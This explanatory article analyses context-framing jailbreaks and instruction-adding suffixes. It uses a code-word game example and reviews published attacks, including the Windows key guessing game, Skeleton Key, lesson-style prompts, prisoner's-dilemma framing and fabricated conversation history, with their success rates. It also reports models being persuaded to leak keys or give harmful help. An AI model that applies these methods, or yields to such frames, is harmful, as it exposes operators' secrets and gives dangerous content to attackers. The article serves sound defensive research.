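# Context-framing attacks on language models, and suffixes that add a second instruction

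## What are context-framing attacks and second-instruction suffixes?

A context-framing attack tries to get a language model to do something it would refuse if asked directly. The attacker first gets the model to accept a harmless-looking setting, called the frame, such as a game with rules. The attacker then appeals to those rules to make the forbidden demand, a step called the redirection. A second-instruction suffix is readable text that an attacker adds after a legitimate request to get the model to take a further action that nobody in charge of the system has approved. If this works, the model answers the request and also carries out the extra action. Both attacks use ordinary language and need no access to the model's internals. Security researchers study them under the broader headings of jailbreaking and prompt injection.

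### What a chat model reads

Before each reply from a chat assistant, the software around the model assembles a single text from the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the application), the conversation so far, and any material the assistant has fetched, such as web pages, emails or tool output. The model receives this text as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and builds its reply by predicting one token at a time.

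Labels inside the text mark where each part comes from. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes the usual roles: system for the standing instructions, user for the person's messages, assistant for the model's earlier replies and, with some providers, a developer role that ranks between system and user. Users never see these labels. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that different model families mark the same role with entirely different sequences of special tokens.

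The labels matter because they encode privilege, or how much authority a piece of text has. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that text under the user label is external, possibly hostile, and needs a response. Text under the tool label is outside material that the model should use but never obey. A label is only a few more tokens in the same stream, so developers rely on training to make the model treat the text accordingly.

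Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers can now prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats form input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection, because they don't distinguish between data and instructions and only predict the next token. David C instead compares them to a "confused deputy", a component with privileges that someone without them can induce to act on their behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and argues that designers can only make an attack less likely and limit the damage.

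### Who may give the model instructions

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to act as an assistant, and part of that training teaches it to refuse certain requests. In its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) says that models should obey users and developers except when their instructions fall into specific categories that call for refusal or extra caution. Developers who build applications on a model can add their own rules. For example, a bank may restrict its assistant to banking, even though safety training doesn't forbid questions about gardening.

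When several parties give a model instructions, some will conflict. OpenAI handles these conflicts with a "chain of command" that gives every instruction a level of authority (*Our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Damianakis and Psounis's survey *SoK* (2026), which introduces a taxonomy of prompt injections called PIAtlas, condenses several vendors' documents into one order of priority.

| Authority | Channels |
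|---|---|
| Absolute | The model developer's hard rules and safety training |
| Full | The provider's system prompt |
| High | The application developer's prompt and most tool descriptions |
| Medium | The user's messages and settings |
| Low or none | The model's own earlier replies and working notes |
| None | Tool outputs, retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files, messages from other agents, automatically saved memories, text quoted inside a user's message |

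By default, text from a lower channel must not override an instruction from a higher one, however authoritative the text sounds. Damianakis and Psounis take this principle from the Model Spec, and they caution that the table summarises vendors' documents and is not a standard. Vendors disagree, for example, about how to rank the model's own earlier replies. This matters for context-framing attacks because a model that accepts a frame does so in one of those replies.

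OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version has an updated chain of command. It also has a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Context is therefore supposed to change what a model does, and a defence that ignored it would stop a lot of useful behaviour as well as false frames.

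### The code word "heron"

Suppose a company runs an assistant whose system prompt contains the code word "heron" and an order never to reveal it. In the table above, the order has high authority and the user's messages have medium authority. The word is part of the system's state, which is everything the system holds while it works: system prompt, conversation, memory, files and keys.

A user who simply asks for the code word gets a refusal, because the request openly conflicts with the order to keep it secret, and the order ranks higher.

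In the framed version, the user starts by proposing a word game, and the model agrees to its rules. One rule requires the host to reveal a hidden word under some condition. A few turns later, the user says that the condition has been met and asks the model to follow the rules. The company's order still applies and the information is the same, but the demand is now presented as the next move in a game the model has already joined, so refusing would break the rules.

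The third version starts with a legitimate question, such as how to reset a password, and adds a sentence asking the assistant to end its answer with the code word. If the attack works, the assistant answers the password question correctly and completely, then adds "heron".

A stranger can also supply the added sentence by placing it at the bottom of a web page, where the assistant will read it when the user asks for a summary of the page. The code word then appears only on the user's screen. To collect it, the stranger needs an outbound channel, which is any route by which text can leave the system, such as a link, an image address, an email, or a tool call. Moving state to someone who is not entitled to it is called exfiltration.

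*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) calls an injection task-preserving if the attacker intends the user's task to finish correctly alongside an unauthorised effect. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send a report to a supervisor. An injected instruction to send it only to the attacker disrupts the task, while an instruction to send it to both preserves it. In the second case the supervisor still receives the report and has no reason to complain, so a correct result is not evidence that the agent did nothing else.

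Researchers run real tests on the same plan as the simple "heron" set-up. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, named for its main result, is a capture-the-flag study (a security exercise in which the attacker has to obtain a hidden string). Damianakis and Psounis list the strategies of winning teams in an earlier contest of this kind, the 2024 SaTML competition. Some teams asked benign questions before the real request, or built up context over several turns. Others obtained the secret one or two characters at a time.

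### Jailbreak and prompt injection

Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target, as an attack on the model's own safety training meant to obtain content the model learned to refuse. They define prompt injection by how it works. Attacker text is combined with instructions from an application or user and overrides them, because the model fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted input. An attack is therefore a prompt injection only if there is such an instruction to override.

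Injections and jailbreaks overlap, but neither category contains the other. Someone who makes a support bot recommend a competitor has broken only the application's rules, so this is an injection but not a jailbreak. The "grandma" exploit, in which a user asks the model to speak as a grandmother who used to recite the forbidden material, is a jailbreak but not an injection if the model has no system prompt. Extracting "heron" is only an injection, because safety training doesn't treat a bird's name as dangerous. Using the same word game to extract weapon-making instructions would be a jailbreak, and also an injection if the application's own rules forbade the subject. System prompt instructions and safety-trained refusals are different obstacles, so a success rate against one is weak evidence about the other.

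Usage varies. Ye and colleagues, for instance, use "chat jailbreaks" for user messages that imitate a more privileged role, and they map this group to direct injection.

PIAtlas has a compact notation for all this. The model's context is

$$C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$$

where $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ the user's message and $d$ a set of data segments, such as retrieved documents, tool outputs and memory contents. The model should follow $s$ and $u$ and treat $d$ strictly as data. An injection inserts attacker text $x$ into this context. If $x$ goes into $u$, the injection is direct, and the attacker is the person typing. If it goes into a segment of $d$, the injection is indirect, and the person typing is usually a victim. David C gives a plain example of the indirect kind: a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model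 to approve it.

The attacker wants the text with the best chance of success:

$$\sup_{x \in V^k} \Pr_{R \sim \mathrm{LLM}(\mathcal{T}(C,x))}\left[\mathrm{JUDGE}(R,O) = \mathrm{True}\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{T}(C,x)$ is the context after the insertion, $R$ is the model's response and $O$ is the attacker's objective. JUDGE is a yes-or-no test of whether the response meets that objective while breaking the rules. The formula contains a probability because models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same text can fail once and succeed the next time. $V^k$ is the set of all sequences of $k$ tokens from the vocabulary $V$. With 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{250}$ sequences, far too many to try, so attackers construct their texts or use a guided search.

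An attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful, so it depends on how the judge decides what counts. In the "heron" case, a program could search each reply for the word, but it would miss a reply that spelled the word backwards or described a long-legged grey bird that stands in ponds.

A judge cannot always recognize an injection from its wording alone. Chang and colleagues imagine a document with the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." This sentence is content to report if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

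### Two meanings of "suffix"

The word "suffix" has two meanings in this literature. A second-instruction suffix is a sentence that any reader can understand, while an optimised suffix is a string, often meaningless to people, that a computer search has found to change a model's behaviour. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known search method, looks for strings that make the model begin its reply by agreeing.

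Published classifications use similar names for two different kinds of added text. When Damianakis and Psounis sorted the categories of earlier schemes, they found that "adversarial suffix/prefix" in a scheme from the security company Palo Alto Networks meant an instruction placed before or after the input. They matched "prefix/suffix manipulation" in a scheme by Hong and colleagues to strings without readable meaning.

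A filter can catch some optimised suffixes by measuring how improbable a text is as language and rejecting gibberish. A polite English sentence asking for one more thing passes such a filter easily. PIAtlas lists other defences against readable instructions: training the model to rank instructions by source, and checking whether the model has drifted from the user's task.

### Six ways of building an injection

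PIAtlas classifies injections by how the attacker builds the text, not by delivery, the attacker's goal or the method of search. Damianakis and Psounis base the scheme on a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction in its context. In this account, the model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against other instructions, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request within a situation and chooses a form of response. An attacker can interfere with any of these steps without changing the request, so there are six classes, one for each step.

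| Class | What the attacker changes | In the "heron" case |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | A command to reveal the word, added to another task or said to cancel earlier orders |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | A request formatted to look like part of the system prompt |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is to inspection | A request in cipher or in another language |
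| Social engineering | The reason to comply | A claim to be the company's administrator |
| Scenario framing | The situation | A game in which disclosing the word is a proper move |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | A demand that the reply open with agreement, or a ban on refusing |

The classes apply to pieces of text, and one attack usually combines several. Damianakis and Psounis call the number six a heuristic. They checked it against 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes. Of these, 779 fitted at least one class, and the other 709 described something other than construction, such as the attacker's goal. None required a seventh class. However, they decided for themselves what counted as construction, so the check is better evidence that the scheme is usable than that no seventh class exists.

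Context-framing attacks fall mainly under scenario framing, a category that covers personas, simulations, fiction and games. Several common agent benchmarks omit this category. The attacker often also secures a small agreement before making the real request, a technique that PIAtlas calls commitment and classifies as social engineering. The redirection can also involve output coercion, for example when the rules of a game permit only a one-word reply, which leaves no room for a refusal. Some frames fall outside scenario framing. A special policy announced in prose is a claim of authority, which counts as social engineering, and a bare statement that a rule does not apply this once counts as instruction manipulation.

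The simplest second-instruction suffix is an "added command", a subtype of instruction manipulation. If the extra action reads as part of the user's task, such as the usual last step of a procedure, PIAtlas calls it task embedding. A suffix that dictates an answer format with a place for the secret also uses output coercion.

PIAtlas labels each turn of a conversation separately and treats the sequence of turns as a matter of delivery. This limits its use for context-framing attacks spread over several turns, which depend on getting the model's agreement first and making the demand later. The taxonomy has labels for the frame and the early agreement, but they cannot show whether the agreement adds to the frame's effect.

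## How does an accepted frame become a harmful demand?

A context-framing attack has four steps. The attacker proposes a harmless frame, gets the model to accept it, adds a rule for the model to follow later, and then invokes that rule to make the real demand. The rule can come before or after the acceptance, and one message can contain several steps. None of the steps needs to look like a forbidden request by itself, so checking each message separately can miss the attack.

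### The four steps in the "heron" game

The attack on the company assistant that guards the code word "heron" begins when a user suggests a guessing game. People often suggest games to chat assistants, and refusing would nearly always be a mistake. The only hint of an attack at this point is that the game involves a hidden word, and the assistant has a word it must keep hidden.

The assistant then agrees to play, and its agreement becomes part of the input for each later answer. Controlled experiments are needed to measure how much that agreement adds to the attack. At this stage the model could set limits without taking anything away from an honest player, for example by offering to play with a word it chooses and leaving the company's information out of the game.

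The user then explains that the host must reveal the hidden word if the guesser gives up. Many guessing games end this way, so the rule isn't suspicious in itself. If the host may choose any word, it can choose "kettle", and the rule never conflicts with the company's order. But if the user adds that the word must be one the assistant already had before the conversation, and that the host may not decline or choose another, the host can only use "heron", and the rule conflicts with the order. The model could find this conflict before play begins by working out what it would have to say when the rule applies. Restrictions that remove every harmless way of playing are a warning sign, because someone who only wants a game has little reason to add them.

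Finally, the user gives up. This message may be only a few words long and contain nothing that a filter reading it alone would block. But the model has the system prompt and the whole conversation in its context, so it can recognize that the word it is about to write is the one the system prompt forbids. It can do this without knowing what the user intends, even if it missed every earlier sign.

The company's order still outranks the user's rule, and OpenAI wants models to follow the spirit as well as the letter of the higher-ranking instruction. The model can therefore end the round without revealing anything.

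### The guessing game that produced Windows keys

A real attack followed this plan closely. *ChatGPT Guessing Game Leads To Users Extracting Free Windows OS Keys* (Figueroa, 2025) describes how researchers obtained product keys, which activate copies of Microsoft Windows. 0DIN, which collects and publishes reports of weaknesses in AI models, released the account in July 2025, a year after the researchers submitted the attack. The attack worked on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose safeguards blocked direct requests for such keys.

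The user proposed a game in which the model would think of a string of characters and the user would try to guess it. The string had to be a real Windows product key, and the model could not use invented data. The model could answer only yes or no until the user gave up, and then it had to reveal the string immediately. In Figueroa's summary, the rules required the model to take part and forbade it to lie. Without the ban on invented data, the model could have kept to the game by making up a key that activates nothing.

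The user then asked for a hint, and the model gave the first few characters of a key. When the user gave up, the model printed the whole key, which was valid.

Figueroa calls the concession the most critical step, a trigger that compelled the model to reveal the answer. But the model had already given away part of the key in a hint before the concession, even though the rules allowed only yes or no. The game may have worked less by making the model follow its rules than by making the key look like an ordinary part of play.

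The researchers also broke up the sensitive phrase with formatting code, so the frame was not the only cause. Figueroa blames safeguards that stopped plain requests but failed to allow for disguised wording. The keys were a mix of home, professional and enterprise versions that often appear on public forums, so the model had probably memorised them from its training text, whereas "heron" exists only in the system prompt. Figueroa suggests that the keys' familiarity may have led the model to misjudge how sensitive they were. TechRadar's *Researcher tricks ChatGPT into revealing security keys* reports that at least one belonged to Wells Fargo Bank, even though such keys are often posted publicly.

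The safeguards occasionally blocked the attack, although starting a new conversation or rewording the request often got around them. Figueroa doesn't say how many attempts were made and reports no trial of the game or the disguise alone. The case therefore shows that the combination could succeed against these models, but not how much the game contributed.

### What the rule demands

In the guessing game, the rule calls for one specific item. Other frames call for a change of policy, a full explanation, a complete set of answers or a high score, and the redirection differs in each case.

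A change of policy has the widest effect because it applies to every later request. In Skeleton Key, a 2024 attack, the user asks the model to add to its safety guidelines instead of abandoning them. With the requested addition, the model would answer everything and put a warning before anything offensive, harmful or illegal. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* includes an example in which the model first refuses. The user then claims that the setting is safe and that the researchers have training in ethics and safety. If the attack works, the model confirms that it has updated its guidelines, which is the acceptance step. The user can then ask for forbidden material directly.

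Microsoft tested the attack in April and May 2024. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B, complied fully with requests about subjects such as explosives, bioweapons and self-harm. GPT-4 resisted when the new policy came in a user's message, but not when the testers put it in the system message. Microsoft concluded that GPT-4's separation of system messages from user messages made it harder for attackers to override its behaviour. The company warned other developers before publishing. It reported no success rates, and its results may not apply to current models.

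A policy frame mentions the safety rules openly, but a lesson frame can leave its rule unstated because people expect a good teacher to explain things fully. *A Simple and Efficient Learning-Style Prompting for LLM Jailbreaking* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HILL, a method that turns a harmful command into questions a curious student might ask. The frame and the demand arrive in a single message, so the model accepts one and complies with the other in the same reply.

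Luo and colleagues tried 50 harmful requests on 22 models. When they asked directly, 16 of the models answered none of the requests. With the lesson frame, the success rate ranged from 18% on OpenAI's o3 to 98% on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They counted a reply as a success if it contained no refusal phrase from a fixed list, so vague or harmless answers could also count. However, rates were similar, at 80% to 96%, when GPT-5 judged the replies of five widely used models. GPT-4 rated how practical the successful answers were on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.38 across the 12 most susceptible models, so successful answers were typically useful to the attacker but often incomplete.

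Luo and colleagues also varied the phrases that presented a request as academic, hypothetical or fictional. The success rate changed little, and versions with no such phrase sometimes did as well. This suggests that turning the command into questions mattered more than labelling it as unreal. On the same 50 requests, the lesson frame succeeded 98% of the time on Claude 4 Sonnet and 92% on GPT-4o. An older method, built on a hypothetical story about an administrator giving orders, succeeded 6% of the time on Claude 4 Sonnet and never on GPT-4o. A model's resistance to one frame therefore poorly predicts its resistance to another.

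When the frame is a list, the model is asked to complete every item, including a harmful one. *SequentialBreak* (Saiem, Shanto and colleagues, 2024) places one harmful item among several harmless ones, in a set of questions, an unfinished dialogue or the levels of a game, and asks the model to deal with them all in one reply. It tested 100 harmful behaviours on six models and scored only the answer to the harmful item. On GPT-4o, the success rate was between 84% and 99%, depending on the template and the judge. Results varied more on other models, even between templates of the same kind. On Llama 3, one dialogue template succeeded at least 98% of the time, and another at most 35%.

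The order of the items mattered too. In one of the game templates, the attack on Llama 3 succeeded only 2% of the time when the harmful item came first, 59% when it came second or third, and 80% when it came fourth. On Gemma 2, the success rate was already 76% with the harmful item in first place and peaked at 98% with it in fifth. Saiem and colleagues think the harmless items draw the model's attention away from the harmful one, but they didn't measure attention. Another possible explanation is that the model has already written three compliant answers by the time it reaches the fourth item, and these set a pattern for the next. Moving the harmful item can't show which explanation is right, because each harmless item placed ahead of it adds both a distraction and a compliant answer.

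A game can also award points for the forbidden answer. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *To Survive, I Must Defect*, adapted the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Police question two suspects separately, and each suspect can talk or stay silent. In the attack, the target model plays both suspects, and the interrogation is about the harmful request. Let $T$ be a suspect's payoff for talking while the other stays silent, $R$ the payoff when both talk, $P$ the payoff when both stay silent, and $S$ the payoff for staying silent while the other talks. The game sets

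$$T > R > P > S$$

Each suspect does better by talking, whatever the other does, because $T > P$ and $R > S$. Both also do better if both talk than if both keep quiet, since $R > P$, which is the reverse of the usual dilemma. So neither suspect has a reason in the game to keep quiet.

Sun and colleagues also grade disclosure from 0, for silence, to 1, for full detail. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two suspects' levels of disclosure and $u_1$ is the first suspect's payoff, then

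$$\frac{\partial u_1}{\partial a_1} = (R-S)\,a_2 + (T-P)(1-a_2) > 0$$

In other words, each extra piece of detail earns more points, however much the other suspect says.

The points are fictional, and the model gains nothing from them. Sun and colleagues propose that it nevertheless behaves as if it were weighing them against safety, and that it favours the riskier answer when

$$\lambda\,\Delta_{\text{game}} > \Delta_{\text{safe}}$$

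Here $\Delta_{\text{safe}}$ is how strongly the model's safety training favours the safer answer, $\Delta_{\text{game}}$ is how much better the riskier answer does in the game, and $\lambda$ is the game's weight. Sun and colleagues call this a "template-over-safety flip" and present it as a conjecture. Their only measure of $\lambda$ is the model's answers, so the inequality restates that the attack worked without explaining why. An explanation would need evidence from inside the model.

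The attack usually succeeded on the tested models, all of which date from 2024 or early 2025. Across three sets of harmful requests and three ways of judging the answers, it succeeded 87% to 100% of the time on six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and 58% to 79% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the largest set, 128 of the 129 failed attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended in open refusals, so a model can recognise a harmful demand inside a game.

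The attack behind these rates used a second language model, which played the police and adjusted its pressure over up to five rounds. Sun and colleagues tested the parts of the attack separately in a smaller experiment, with 50 requests to GPT-4o-mini and two judging methods. Role-play alone succeeded 60% or 54% of the time, depending on the method. Adding the game and its payoffs raised this to 84% or 80%, and adding the second model raised it to 100%. This is better evidence than the Windows case that adding a game to a story can make an attack more successful. However, the experiment didn't include a game of similar length in which disclosure earned no points, so some of the gain may come from the extra text.

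The study also helps explain why an attacker might combine a game with disguised wording, as in the Windows case. Two filters that screen messages before they reach the model detected most of the attack messages, because the messages stated the harmful aim openly. When Sun and colleagues altered the spelling of the alarming words, the filters detected far fewer messages, but the game still got the request past the model's own training.

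### What separates an attack from an honest game

"Possible Worlds", one of 0DIN's attack categories, covers attempts to get around safeguards with imaginary settings in which different ethics or rules apply. Many novels and games also have such settings, so a model that refused all of them would be of little use to writers, players and teachers.

Some honest requests even need the frame to make sense. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) includes a test question about how to obliterate a city and win the round in a strategy board game. Without the game, the question sounds like a request for help with mass murder, so a model that ignored the frame would get it wrong. The model in the example treats it as a question about tactics and explains how a player might drain a city's resources or cut its supply lines, though it also adds a largely unnecessary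 caution about violence.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that has the same topic, grammatical form and output format, and puts each one inside the same role-play text. The two prompts then share a persona and scenario but make different demands, only one of which has a harmful goal.

A useful check is whether the answer would still do harm outside the frame. Advice on draining a board-game city's resources wouldn't help anyone attack a real city, but a product key revealed in a game still activates Windows, and "heron" is still the company's code word after the game ends.

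| Frame | A demand that stays inside it | A demand that leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | Reveal a word that the host chose for the game | Reveal a working product key |
| Revised policy | Add a warning to sensitive material that the model may provide | Replace every refusal with a warning |
| Lesson | Explain in general how something works | Give enough detail to carry out a harmful act |
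| List | Answer a set of harmless questions | Answer an item that the model would refuse on its own |
| Game with payoffs | Choose whether a character talks or stays silent | Earn points for real harmful instructions |

Sometimes the demand openly contradicts the frame. 0DIN reports an attack on several models in which the user claims to want to prevent unwanted behaviour, such as getting around paywalls, but then asks for step-by-step techniques and tells the model to leave out the countermeasures. Someone trying to prevent the behaviour would want the countermeasures most of all, so a model can detect the mismatch without knowing anything else about the user.

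Lessons are harder to judge. A student may have good reasons to ask for more detail, and a general explanation can gradually turn into usable instructions without any single sentence leaving the frame. Luo and colleagues found that models were bad at telling harmful lessons from safe requests. As a control, they made the original harmful commands safe by adding a negation or changing a noun, such as replacing a bomb with a bomb-shaped cake. All nine models in this test answered the safe requests less often than the harmful lessons. GPT-4o, for example, answered 64% of the safe requests and 92% of the lessons.

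Luo and colleagues conclude that the models may rely on alarming words instead of understanding what a request is for. The comparison isn't perfect, because the safe requests were still worded as commands while the lessons were questions, but another result also supports their conclusion. Paraphrasing the requests before giving them to GPT-4o raised the share of safe ones it answered from 64% to 86% and hardly changed the lessons' success rate. An instruction to put safety before helpfulness cut the lessons' success rate on Claude 4 Sonnet from 98% to 20%, but it also reduced the share of safe requests that the model answered from 74% to 56%.

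## Does getting the model to agree first make a difference?

Language models are often more likely to comply with a request if they have just complied with a milder one of the same kind. In one large experiment, adding such an exchange raised compliance from 47% to 83%. The exchange includes both the model's agreement and an answer it can imitate, and experiments with invented conversations suggest that the answer matters more.

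One team in the 2024 SaTML secret-extraction contest had already reported a similar effect, saying that harmless opening questions made the model more cooperative later. This evidence is anecdotal, so it can't show how large the effect is or what causes it.

### The Wharton experiments

Psychologists call asking for something small and then for something larger the "foot in the door" method. Researchers at Wharton, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, tested it on language models along with six other principles of persuasion. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues published the main results in PNAS in May 2026, in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*.

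The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which all reason in writing before they answer. Every conversation ended with a request for help making one of six regulated substances. The researchers picked substances that the models refused to discuss only some of the time, so that persuasion could make a difference. For each principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt meant to match it in length, tone and context. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and type of prompt, or 126,000 in all.

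| Principle | What the persuasive version added, in the published example | Control | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model first grants a milder request | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A sister asks, instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | Other students commonly ask the same thing | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A famous scientist asks, instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | The system is about to restart | 54% | 63% |
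| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has taken more trouble to help | 24% | 31% |
| All seven | | 35.3% | 51.3% |

Each principle raised compliance on each model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Commitment had the largest effect, with an average gain of 36 percentage points, compared with about 12 for the other six. But Meincke and colleagues warn against treating the table as a ranking, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each prompt.

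A language model graded the replies as no help, partial help or full help. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, says the models complied "in some capacity" at these rates, so the figures seem to include partial help and to overstate how often a user would have got complete instructions. Human raters checked 70 of the conversations, and their grades correlated with the grading model's at about 0.73.

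A one-sentence frame can have a large effect in a single message, without any earlier agreement from the model. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 helped with a steroid 6% of the time when the scene involved a woman the model had "never seen before" and 66% of the time when the woman was a sister. This is an extreme case, since the same change added only 22 percentage points across all models and substances.

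Persuasion had worked even better in a pilot on an older model, GPT-4o mini. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) report that it raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0% across 28,000 conversations. In one test, the user asked the model to call them a jerk, a harmless request that it usually declined. The model complied 19% of the time when asked directly, and 100% of the time after it had called the user a milder name.

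The researchers attribute the smaller gain in the main study to the newer models' reasoning and to a more serious request. The newer models also sometimes recognised a tactic and wrote in their reasoning that the user was flattering them. According to Dolan, compliance fell sharply when this happened, so the researchers made some prompts subtler, for example by placing the time of a restart in a long list of dull details. The 16-point average therefore comes from carefully written prompts, and clumsier ones could do worse than a plain request.

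### What an earlier answer adds

In the published commitment example, the control is the question alone. The persuasive version first adds an exchange in which the model answers a question about a milder, related substance. By the time the target question comes, the model has agreed to help, the subject is already under discussion, and the conversation contains a sample answer with a certain form and level of detail. The 36-point gain is the combined effect of these three differences.

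The choice of control matters too. With the same models and substances, the bare question succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 23% for a similar question from a stranger in an imagined scene. That gap is as large as the effect of most of the principles.

An experiment could separate the three ingredients by changing only what comes before the final request.

| Before the final request | What this adds |
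|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing |
| The model answers a neutral factual question | The subject |
| The model promises to help but gives no answer | The subject and agreement |
| The user pastes in an answer to a milder request | The subject and a sample answer |
| The model grants a milder request on another subject | Agreement and a sample answer |
| The model grants a milder request on the same subject | All three |

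The final request would have the same wording every time, and the judge would see only that request and the reply to it. The researchers would also need to include the conversations in which the model refused the milder request. If they left these out, they would keep mostly the cases where the model was already likely to help, and the effect of agreement would look larger than it is.

No study has all six conditions, but several have tested parts of this design. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested the neutral question on nine models, including the three from the Wharton study. Each of the 60 final requests was for a negative opinion about a class of real institutions. In one condition, the model first answered a factual question on the same topic.

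This lowered compliance on all nine models, by an average of 17.8 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 29.8% to 0.3%, GPT-5 mini from 46.0% to 11.5%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 14.2% to 3.7%. In the Wharton study, these models had become more compliant after granting a milder request, so a shared subject and a friendly exchange probably can't explain that increase. But opinions about institutions are very different from drug synthesis, so the result may not apply to drug synthesis. A neutral answer may also set a pattern that a blunt opinion would break.

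The Wharton study includes a condition close to the pasted-answer one. In its reciprocity example, the user supplies instructions for the milder substance in both versions of the prompt. The models complied 24% and 31% of the time, less often than with the bare question and much less often than after writing such an answer themselves. This could mean that a sample answer helps only if the model wrote it, but the prompts also differed in other ways, and experiments with invented conversations suggest otherwise.

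### Invented agreement

A chat model has only the text of the conversation, so it can't check whether it wrote the replies attributed to it. An attacker can therefore try to fake an earlier reply in which the model agrees, instead of getting it to agree.

In *Response Attack*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had another model reword a harmful question and write an answer, then presented both to the target model as an earlier exchange and asked for more in a final message. They counted a reply as a success only if GPT-4o gave it the highest harmfulness score.

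The reworded question alone succeeded 48.5% of the time. Adding an invented full answer and a follow-up request raised the rate to 78.7%. When the researchers replaced the full answer with a sentence that only agreed to help, the rate was 40.5%, lower than for the reworded question alone. Agreement was clearly much less effective than a full answer, but this doesn't prove that it is useless, since the follow-up may have made less sense without an answer to refer to.

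An outline without details was nearly as effective as the full answer, at 73.3%. This result is more worrying because the target model supplies the missing details. Someone who supplies a full harmful answer already has much of what the attack is meant to obtain.

Miao and colleagues also put the whole exchange into a single message and removed the speaker labels. The attack still succeeded 74.8% of the time, so in this experiment it mattered little whether the answer appeared to come from the model. This conflicts with the simplest reading of the Wharton reciprocity result. However, Miao and colleagues supplied an answer to the harmful question itself, while the Wharton prompts supplied one about a milder substance, and the two studies used different models. An experiment that varied both the content of the sample answer and its apparent author could resolve the conflict.

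An earlier study had shown that adding invented replies in which a model agrees with statements can make it agree more often with new ones. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked models whether they agreed with stereotypes about various groups of people. Vicuna, an open model from 2023, agreed 7% of the time on average. It agreed 69% of the time after the researchers added two invented replies in which it had agreed with similar statements.

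For that test, the researchers used a programming interface that lets the caller write the conversation history. Users of an ordinary chat page can only type messages, but Wei and colleagues found that models often treated a message formatted to look like conversation history as real history. When asked to repeat its last reply, a model usually repeated the invented reply in the message. Keeping the real history on a secure server is therefore only a partial defence.

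The effect of invented agreement on requests for forbidden content varied widely between models. Adding it to a simple command to ignore instructions raised the success rate from 2% to 66% on one version of Vicuna, but the rate stayed at 1% on Llama 3 and at zero on Llama 2. Adding sample answers as well lowered the Vicuna rate to 37%, possibly because their harmful content prompted refusals. Wei and colleagues counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so the successes may include useless answers.

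These results make "commitment" a slightly misleading name for the effect, because a model can respond to an agreement it never gave, whereas a person who keeps a promise remembers making it. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn from human writing that people tend to do what they have agreed to, and that later training rewards cooperative replies. A simpler possibility is that models tend to continue a conversation the way it has been going. Both explanations predict more compliance after a compliant answer, so researchers have also looked inside models, for example during Crescendo, an attack that gradually moves a conversation from harmless questions to harmful ones.

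The assistant's agreement to play the "heron" game may therefore matter less than what it says during play. Once it gives a hint about the word, it has produced a sample of the forbidden answer, much as ChatGPT did when it gave the first characters of a Windows key. The attacker would not have that sample if the assistant refused to give the first hint.

### More turns or more tries?

Many attacks use longer conversations, and their designers often report that these work better than single messages. *AutoAdv* (2025), for example, reports a success rate of 86% with five turns and 35% with one. It attributes the gain to steering the model gradually and using its earlier replies.

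A five-turn conversation also gives the attacker five chances. If a single message had a 35% chance of success on every request, and the attempts were independent, at least one of five messages would succeed 88% of the time. In practice, five separate messages would probably do worse than this, because requests vary in difficulty and a model may refuse some of them however often someone asks. But repeated attempts alone could still produce a large gap between one turn and five, so such a gap is weak evidence for gradual persuasion.

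*SEMA-Auto* (2026) makes this objection in general terms. If researchers count a multi-turn attack as successful when any turn works, they should compare it with a single-message attack that gets the same number of attempts. If the conversation does worse than those separate attempts, its length hasn't helped. *SEMA-Auto* scores only the last turn so that every attack gets one chance.

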